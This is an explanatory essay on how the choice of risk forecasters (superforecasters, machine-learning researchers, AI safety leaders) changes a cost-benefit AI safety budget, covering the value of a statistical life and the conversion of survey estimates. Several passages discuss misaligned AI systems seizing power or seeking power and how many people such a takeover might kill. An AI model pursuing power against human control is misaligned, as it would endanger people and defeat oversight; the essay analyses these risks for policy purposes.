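# How the choice of risk forecasters changes the optimal AI safety budget

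## The budget question and the terms it uses

Economists can estimate how much a society should pay to make a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) less likely. They use cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to judge road-safety and pollution rules. They estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, put a money value on preventing them, and compare the total with the measure's cost. For AI, this method requires the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody can calculate from past records. Several groups have estimated that probability, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

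Suppose a finance ministry official has a formula for the AI safety budget and lacks only the probability to put into it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (the middle one when the answers are ranked) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median machine-learning researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5%, and the median in a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was 25%, about 66 times the lowest figure. Even with everything else in the formula fixed, including the population, the value of a life and what the money buys, these figures give three very different budgets, and the official can submit only one.

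The three figures differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. The 0.38% covers extinction alone, while the other two also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Before choosing whom to believe, the official has to work out how much of the gap would remain if everyone answered the same question.

### What a small risk of death is worth

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how government economists measure it when the risk is death. They start with a small cut in a citizen's chance of dying this year, often 1 in 10,000. They can ask a representative sample of people what they would pay for that cut. Or they can look at how much people already spend on bike helmets and smoke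 alarms, and how much extra employers have to pay someone to service a nuclear reactor or fly a new type of plane. American agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

Economists work out the value of a statistical life, or VSL, from these small payments. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks. It is not a price for anyone's own certain death or for the death of a particular person, and it is reliable only for roughly similar risks.

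American regulators value each death averted at $10 million or somewhat more. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty. Agencies also discount benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At the highest rate Shulman and Thornley mention, 7% a year, a death averted ten years from now counts for about half as much as one averted today.

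*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method used for traffic and pollution to AI. It multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000, the amount an average American should be willing to pay to avoid the risk. This is more than the country's yearly output, or gross domestic product (GDP), which is about $85,000 per person.

The $100,000 looks less absurd as a single payment than as a share of one year's income. It protects the rest of a person's life, which for the average American is perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger comes once, at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment over the years before it, and Jones puts the yearly cost at 5–10% of income. That is an upper limit, because it assumes the money removes the whole 1% risk. No known programme would do that, so the budget also depends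 on how much of the risk money can remove.

By the same multiplication, the official's three probabilities imply that a person should pay $38,000 at 0.38%, $500,000 at 5%, and $2.5 million at 25%. The last figure is about 29 years of GDP per head, which no country could raise. The multiplication no longer makes sense for amounts this large, because people revealed their VSL by giving up a little income for a little safety. Someone who has already given up half their income will be much less willing to give up the next dollar. A usable model has to make each further dollar harder to give up, as Jones's does, so a probability ten times higher does not produce a budget ten times larger.

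### The people who supply the probability

Machine-learning researchers, in surveys by the research group AI Impacts, are people who have published papers at leading AI venues, whether or not they work on safety. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the answers of 2,778 of them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and caution that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

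Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, on questions that resolved within months or a few years. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute brought a group of them together with domain experts, who were recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk such as AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* credits the superforecasters with accuracy "over short time horizons", which does not cover forecasts for 2100.

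Safety researchers are people who work to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Many presumably chose this work because they already thought the risk was serious, so a high average risk estimate among them is unsurprising.

The groups overlap, since a safety researcher who publishes at a leading venue can also be in the AI Impacts sample. They may also mean different things by a percentage. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the remark and added that inside a laboratory a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An official who enters 10% in a formula treats it as a probability like the ones behind the wage studies. If the speaker meant something closer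 to a risk that is worrying but hard to quantify, the budget will look far more exact than the opinion behind it.

The official also cannot rely on the forecasters to resolve their disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

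### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction means that everyone dies, but the organisers of the XPT also counted any fall in world population below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A few hundred people alive in bunkers would therefore still have counted as extinction.

Catastrophe means that a large share of humanity dies. In the XPT, the threshold was 10% within five years. Shulman and Thornley use a much higher threshold for a "global catastrophe", at least 5 billion deaths. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* notes that a related term, "global catastrophic risk", has no single precise definition. Two people can therefore give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" only because they define it differently.

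Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not large numbers of people die when it happens. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from mass death in a statement that Axios quoted. He expects humanity to lose control of a superintelligence built without better methods of alignment (making an AI system do what people intend), and says that in that case most people "could die". Surveys often combine the two outcomes. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as one event. The term "existential risk" also combines them, since it covers anything that permanently destroys humanity's potential. "Doom", the word used in most press reports, is even less precise.

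A VSL is easy to apply to extinction because everyone dies, so a 1% chance of extinction is a 1% chance of death for each person. This gives Jones's figure of $100,000. For a catastrophe, the analyst also needs to know what share of people die. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone faces the same risk and that the world population is below 9 billion, so a catastrophe by their definition gives each person at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying.

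For disempowerment that share is mostly guesswork. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a takeover by AI systems would kill large fractions of humanity but probably not all of it. It warns that the topic is very speculative, and adds that whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90% shouldn't much change anyone's actions. That may well be right for someone deciding whether takeover is worth working on, but for an official who prices deaths, the benefit is 3.6 times as large at 90% as at 25%.

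The table applies a VSL of $10 million to a 1% chance of each outcome.

| Outcome, at a probability of 1% | Risk of death per person | Willingness to pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe, at least 5 billion deaths | at least 0.56% | at least $56,000 |
| Catastrophe, at least 10% of people die | at least 0.1% | at least $10,000 |
| Disempowerment, 90% of people die | 0.9% | $90,000 |
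| Disempowerment, 25% of people die | 0.25% | $25,000 |
| Disempowerment, nobody dies | 0% | $0 |

The last row is difficult to value. Almost everyone would consider a permanent loss of control over the human future a harm even if everyone survived, but a VSL leaves it out because wages for dangerous jobs and prices of smoke alarms contain no information about it. An analyst can count only the deaths, which gives too low a figure, or treat disempowerment as extinction, which overstates the deaths and may or may not make up for omitting the loss of control. Jones comes close to the second approach. He cites the medians from the AI Impacts survey as estimates of existential risk and then models a catastrophe that kills everyone, though his own starting value is a more cautious 1%.

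Even for extinction, a VSL is incomplete because it covers only people alive now. Jones gives future generations no weight in his main calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend that choice for democratic governments on political grounds. They argue that a government that treated the non-existence of future people as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny cuts in risk, and would lose their support. For someone who cares a good deal about future people, a VSL-based budget is a lower bound.

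### Who holds the budget, and what they have to do

Most of the models assume a national planner, a single decision-maker who divides a country's output between consumption and safety, so their answers are shares of GDP. Gilson (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Jones teaches, reports Jones's result as at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Only a government could act on a figure that large, and even one country may be too small a unit. Shulman and Thornley imagine a $1 trillion programme that would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative assumptions, it would cost more than it is worth to the United States alone, but a coalition of countries that split the cost would gain, because the programme would protect people in all of them.

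A philanthropic funder, by contrast, has a fixed sum, may count lives in any country, and wants to know whether its next grant would do more good in AI safety than elsewhere. A budget expressed as a share of GDP doesn't help much with that decision. The funder still needs the probability, because the value of a grant that reduces a risk depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

An AI laboratory might also set a safety budget, and it has reasons to set it too low. It bears all the expense and delay of its own caution, while nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company. In his interview with Gilson, Jones describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each laboratory reasons that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it may be a safer developer than its rivals.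 So a laboratory could accept the same 5% as a government, use the same VSL, and still set a much smaller budget.

Whoever sets the budget first needs to collect the estimates together with the exact questions that produced them, then convert them to the same event over the same period, since over 10% within a decade and 0.38% by 2100 are not directly comparable. The next step is to compute a spending figure from each estimate, and see how much the figure changes with the source of the probability and whether a particular programme is worth funding at every estimate or only at the high ones. Only then is it worth weighing the forecasters against each other and settling on one sum. An official who starts by picking the most credible group may be choosing between answers to different questions, or may spend months on a dispute that would not have changed the budget.

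## What each group was asked and what it answered

The official's 5% for machine-learning researchers comes from one of several similar questions in the same questionnaire, and the median answer to another was 10%. The 25% for safety leaders comes from a question that does not mention AI. The official needs to know what each group was asked before using either figure in a formula.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2023

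AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 of the people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They kept the invitation vague about the topic and offered most people $50 or an equal donation. By the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023, 15% had replied (2,778 people).

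Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The loss-of-control question had the same outcome but gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added at the end.

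The 1,321 people asked the general question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 661 people asked the loss-of-control question gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The 655 people asked the 100-year question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

Almost everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will eventually exist and divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

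The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the three extinction questions, the standard deviation was between 22 and 26 percentage points, larger than any of the means. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. An official could therefore cite either a median of 5% or a mean of 16% from the same question, and both would be accurate summaries of the answers.

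### How the wording moved the answers

The answers to the general question and the loss-of-control question are inconsistent. If humanity dies out or permanently loses its power because it cannot control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused the disaster, so the loss-of-control outcome cannot be more probable than the general one. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, and the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

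Nobody saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and the much smaller 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, 5% and 10%. The words "inability to control" plausibly bring to mind a particular route to disaster that many people who saw only the general question did not think of or did not give much weight.

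Adding a time limit should lower the answer or leave it unchanged. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by 1.8 points. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, called it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. Most respondents seem to have thought so too, or else paid little attention to the time limit.

The mean answer to the long-run question, 9%, is harder to explain. It is well below the 14% to 19% on the extinction questions, although largely the same people answered. It should be higher, because "extremely bad" outcomes include at least extinction and perhaps much else, and because respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. The format may be responsible. People who have to divide 100% among good, middling and bad outcomes will probably give the worst one a smaller number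 than people asked about it alone.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

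On the general question, the median had risen from 5% to 10%, but the mean only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the mean answer from 1,489 people was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and takes the spread to mean that the field cannot agree on anything.

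The median can double when ten or fewer respondents in a hundred move from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and both of these are popular. In 2023, 51.4% of those who got the loss-of-control question answered 10% or more, so the median was 10%. On the other two questions the share was somewhere between 41% and 50%, so the median was 5%. In December 2024 the share for all three questions together was 51%. A finance ministry that used the median would have doubled its probability between the two surveys, while one that used the mean would have raised it by about an eighth.

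The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts draws its names from published papers and these companies have been publishing less and less at the venues it uses. The survey may therefore be worst at capturing the views of the people closest to the most advanced systems.

The answers were also nearly two years old when they appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace than the current one while 38% chose a faster one. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether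 opinion changed. Still, the people who gave a median of 10% in December 2024 might well give a higher one today.

### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 5% chance to AI causing either human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Headlines reported this as the chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her reply to critics, that the wording leaves it unclear how much of the 5% belongs to literal extinction. She writes that there is some evidence the share is low. For example, some respondents described dangers other than extinction in their comments.

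Nobody can recover the split from the published answers, so an official who assigns a monetary value to deaths cannot tell how much the 5% overstates the risk of dying.

People who already fear AI may also have been more willing to fill in the form. With response rates of 15% and 10%, a determined minority could in principle shift the result. Grace's best evidence against this is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so safety researchers cannot have been a large part of the sample.

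Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, so the questions about extinction did not make people quit in protest. One of these questions had three versions, and only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version. The rest had received one of the other two, though critics supposed they had skipped the question.

Grace reports some skew in who replied. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often than average, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. These two biases affect the results in different directions, and neither looks large enough to change the median much. It is harder to rule out that researchers who consider the exercise pointless deleted the invitation. In 2024 AI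 Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and only 12 gave any. Two of them said one reason was that they disliked the effects such research might have.

People who say 5% may not mean 5%, and this objection could reduce the budget more than any other. Karger and colleagues, who ran the XPT, found that a group of college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". If machine-learning researchers were equally sensitive to the form of the question, the $500,000 per person that follows from a 5% risk at a VSL of $10 million would fall to around 50 cents.

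Grace doubts that the effect carries over. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant a minuscule chance. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably come across other examples of rare events, yet their figures were similar to the others' or somewhat higher. She adds that researchers have observed the effect only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

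These replies make it unlikely that the typical researcher meant one in a million. They are less useful for judging whether a typical researcher who wrote 5% would have written 2% on another day, and Grace says the figures are rough estimates, not reliable forecasts. An official can reasonably treat the survey as evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the exact figure depends too much on wording and round numbers to be the only basis for a budget.

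### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts privately, then debated them in teams and updated them. The experts included specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so the expert figures for AI come from only some of the 80.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Both questions were only about deaths, so a participant who expected AI to take control but leave most people alive could have given a very low answer to both.

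The groups disagreed even more about the near future. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050, while the AI experts' was 0.02% and 1.1%. The experts' figure was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The factor of 200 deserves little weight, since hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between one in a million and one in 5,000. Still, the gap is smallest for 2100, which matters for anyone setting a budget for the next decade.

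Individual answers across the tournament varied far more than the group medians. Seven people put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the remaining superforecasters and experts combined, the 5th percentile was about 0.0001% and the 95th was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. Four months of debate did little to bring the two groups together, so their final medians are close to their initial ones.

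These are the oldest of the official's figures, from a tournament that ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute now regularly questions AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, and checks their forecasts as events unfold. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The XPT used the same threshold, so the new answers are the natural replacement for the 2022 catastrophe figures.

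### Safety researchers

The 25% comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the highest was 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

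The question names no cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also count. Most of those present probably had AI mainly in mind, but one respondent attributed most of their estimate to side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if the humans of today were gone. A third put extinction alone below 10% and expected most of the danger to come from a loss of control that might not even be bad. An official who used this survey's 25% as the probability that AI kills everyone would therefore overstate the respondents' estimate, though the published answers don't show by how much.

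Selection affects this survey much more than the AI Impacts ones, because its respondents had both chosen to work on these dangers and been invited. One critic complained that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and guessed that this circle accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the group leaned that way but thought the critic overstated how much the event's reading material had influenced the answers.

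A much broader group works on AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on such risks for at least two years. Fewer than half listed AI that pursues its own goals against human ones as an area of expertise, and more listed governance failures or systems that nobody can interpret. The summit's median is weak evidence of what most of these people would answer.

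Two older surveys show how much the choice of respondents and the format can change the result, even among safety researchers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and received 44 replies. He asked how likely the future was to have "drastically less" value than it might have had because of a given cause. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The means were about 30% and 40%.

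A survey from the year before covered several of the same organisations. Its 75 respondents estimated the probability of existential catastrophe due to AI, including catastrophes caused by people misusing it, which should have made their answers higher than those in Bensinger's survey. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For the following 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

MIRI staff are one reason for the difference. They made up 5 of the 27 people who named their employer in Bensinger's survey, and their mean answer to the question about AI systems' behaviour was 80%. In the earlier survey, only 1 in 43 worked there. But leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer lowers Bensinger's median for that question only from 30% to 26%, so most of the gap must have other causes. One may be the answer format. Bensinger let people write any number, while the earlier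 survey offered a list that started from the lowest option and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. This may have made small probabilities seem like the normal answer.

Neither survey helps much in setting a budget based on deaths, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been even if no one dies.

Individual safety researchers also give their own figures in public. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of the companies, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. The interviews show that some insiders hold such views, but an average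 of their figures would mean very little, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample.

### The estimates side by side

The figures in the table are the respondents' own, before any adjustment for the question they were asked or the period it covered.

| Source | Date | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
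| Same survey | October 2023 | The same outcome, from inability to control AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Same survey | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Same survey | October 2023 | "Extremely bad" impact, if high-level machine intelligence exists | Long run | 5% | 9% |
| Machine-learning researchers, Portfolio | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | 10% | 18.3% |
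| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% | – |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.02%; 1.1%; 3% | – |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | – |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% | – |
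| Safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Safety researchers, Bensinger's survey | May 2021 | Future drastically worse, too little safety research | None | 20% | about 30% |
| Same survey | May 2021 | Future drastically worse, AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | about 40% |
| Safety researchers, earlier survey | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
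| Same survey | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |

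## Converting the answers to the same event and the same period

A budget model like Jones's starts from the baseline risk, δ0, the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and that the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. None of the survey answers is an estimate of exactly this probability. Some also count outcomes in which people survive, most cover the period to 2100 or beyond, and some allow for the chance that nobody builds such AI. Nearly all probably assume a good deal of future safety work. An official can correct for each difference, but every correction needs a further assumption, and the one about when the danger comes matters most.

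### Separating extinction from disempowerment

To find how much of the safety leaders' 25% is extinction risk, the official needs to know how likely everyone is to die if humanity loses control. Redwood Research guesses about 25% for cases where misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Of this, 15 percentage points come from the systems' industrial expansion, which could destroy the environment people live in, 5 from the struggle for power, and 4 from systems whose goals include killing people.

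If everyone at the summit had such a takeover in mind, their 25% implies about a 6% chance of extinction. The same adjustment reduces the machine-learning researchers' 5% to 1.25%. The safety leaders' estimate is then 16 times the superforecasters' estimate, down from 66 times.

The correction is fragile because it depends on whether the AI systems would care about people even slightly. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually use, so a faint motive might be enough, and Redwood considers such a motive about 85% likely. A reader who replied to the notes put the probability no higher than 10–15%. At that level, extinction would be the normal result of a takeover and would make up most of the 25%. The notes also count any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. Many of the people who would die late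 in that period have not been born yet, and a VSL-based budget leaves them out.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for past events that resemble the arrival of a superhuman AI. Based on these comparisons, the expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the probability of extinction, and existential risk was in between. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and full of subjective judgements. The comparisons support using a smaller probability for extinction than for the combined event, but they don't show that it should be a quarter as large.

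The official could instead keep the whole 5% and value its parts separately. On Redwood Research's figures, 1.25 points are extinction and 3.75 points are takeovers that some people survive. About 35% of people die in those takeovers, which adds 1.3 points and brings each person's risk of death to about 2.6%. The remaining 2.4 points are the chance of living on without any control over the future. An official who considers that half as bad as death adds 1.2 points and enters 3.8%. The official can't get the "half" from a wage study, but stating it is better than leaving it implicit in a choice between 1.25% and 5%.

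The tournament figures need a correction in the other direction, because the superforecasters' 0.38% excludes disasters that kill many people but not everyone. Their median for a catastrophe was 2.13%, which leaves roughly 1.75 percentage points for catastrophes short of extinction, though subtracting one median from another isn't exact. A person's risk of death rises from 0.38% to about 0.56% if these catastrophes kill a tenth of humanity, the lowest share that counts as a catastrophe, and to about 1.3% if they kill half.

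### From a century to a decade

The simplest way to shorten the period is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that every year is equally dangerous. There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100. If p is the probability of extinction by 2100, the chance of getting through all 74 years is 1 − p. The chance of getting through one year is the 74th root of that, and the chance of getting through ten years is the same root raised to the tenth power. So:

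ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(10/74)

For a p of 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^0.135, or about 0.69%. The table applies the formula first to each group's original estimate and then to the extinction part alone, using one quarter as the extinction share for the two groups whose answers included disempowerment.

| Group | To 2100, as given | Ten years | Extinction part, to 2100 | Ten years, extinction part |
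|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| XPT AI experts | 3% | 0.41% | 3% | 0.41% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | 5% | 0.69% | 1.25% | 0.17% |
| Safety leaders | 25% | 3.8% | 6.25% | 0.87% |

The row for machine-learning researchers assumes their answers apply to the period up to 2100, although nobody asked them about that date. Some were asked about the next 100 years, and at a constant rate their 5% over that period is 0.51% per decade. The others were given no time limit, so no formula can convert their answers to a risk per decade.

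The ten-year period is also a choice. Jones tries periods from 5 to 20 years. He treats his 1% as the risk over two decades in one place and over one decade in another. At a constant hazard, extending the period to 20 years raises the 0.69% to 1.4%.

### When the danger comes

Assuming a constant hazard makes more sense for earthquakes than for AI. Today's systems presumably can't kill everyone, so most of the danger begins when somebody builds one that can. After that, people may quickly lose control of such systems or learn to manage them, and either way the risk falls in later years. The next ten years could therefore contain almost none of the century's risk or nearly all of it.

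The superforecasters' medians for 2030 (0.0001%) and 2050 (0.03%) provide a check on the formula. The formula gives 0.05% for the ten years to 2036, which is more than they expected by 2050. A straight line between the two medians gives about 0.009% by 2036, less than a fifth of the formula's result. For the tournament's AI experts, who gave 0.02% and 1.1%, a straight line gives 0.34%, close to the formula's 0.41%.

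The superforecasters gave these dates in 2022 and expected slow progress. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. Their forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was too low. If they also expected the danger too late, some of the risk they placed after 2050 belongs in the next decade.

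The safety leaders expect AGI much sooner. The organisers of the February 2026 summit asked them when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, and 73% named 2035 or earlier. If the danger follows within a few years of such AI, at least half of the risk they estimate falls before 2036. Half is 12.5% for extinction or disempowerment and about 3.1% for extinction alone, compared with 3.8% and 0.87% from the formula.

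Few forecasters are sure enough about dates to place the whole risk within the decade. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, put his 10th percentile for the arrival of superintelligence at 2027 and his 90th at 2195.

The formula can make a small estimate too low by a factor of 7.4 at most, because the risk over ten years can't be larger than the risk to 2100. But it can make the estimate too high by any factor, since someone who expects no dangerous AI before 2040 should enter a ten-year risk of almost zero.

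Timing also affects the size of the gap between the groups. If we assume each group's hazard is constant over time, the safety leaders' ten-year extinction risk is 17 times the superforecasters'. If we use each group's own dates for the arrival of dangerous AI, it is about 340 times (3.1% against 0.009%). Converting the answers to the same event and period therefore does not close the gap, because much of the disagreement is about timing.

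Asking people directly about the next ten years avoids the conversion. Hubinger put the chance of extinction in that period at over 10%, and a participant in the online discussion of the summit survey put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. These are individual opinions, though, and among the group medians, only the tournament's has a date before 2100.

### Estimates that assume advanced AI

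Some questions ask respondents to suppose that advanced AI exists. The AI Impacts question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence did so, while the tournament's main questions did not. To turn a conditional answer into an unconditional one, the official multiplies:

risk = probability that advanced AI arrives × risk if it arrives

Estimates by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, quoted in Hadshar's write-up of the tournament's AI results, show how much a forecast can depend on what it assumes. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build powerful AI systems able to plan and pursue goals. Assuming at each step that the earlier ones had happened, he then gave an 80% chance of strong incentives to build such systems, a 40% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and a 65% chance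 that some would seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplying all four gives about 14%. Someone who already assumes the first step should leave out its 65%, which gives about 21%.

The tournament's organisers put conditional questions to participants in a follow-up survey. The 78 superforecasters who replied had a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median was 1% when they were asked to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same condition. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts. Some of that rise may come from the wording, because the follow-up question was about "human extinction" and named no cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%.

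The same superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying 13% by 1% gives 0.13%, a little over half of their 0.225%. The rest could come from AGI that arrives after 2070 or from AI that falls short of AGI, and multiplying the medians of separate questions rarely gives an exact match.

Separating the two parts lets the official accept one and reject the other. Suppose the official agrees with the superforecasters about how dangerous AGI would be, but thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2070, where they put it at 13%. The product is 0.9%, about seven times as high as theirs. The superforecasters' low forecast depends heavily on a view about timing that many people in the field would now dispute.

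This 0.9% should not all be moved into the next few years, because the superforecasters placed most of the danger long after AGI's arrival. Their median probability of extinction, assuming AGI arrived by 2070, was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' medians were 6% and 7%, which fits much better with a danger that comes soon after AGI or not at all.

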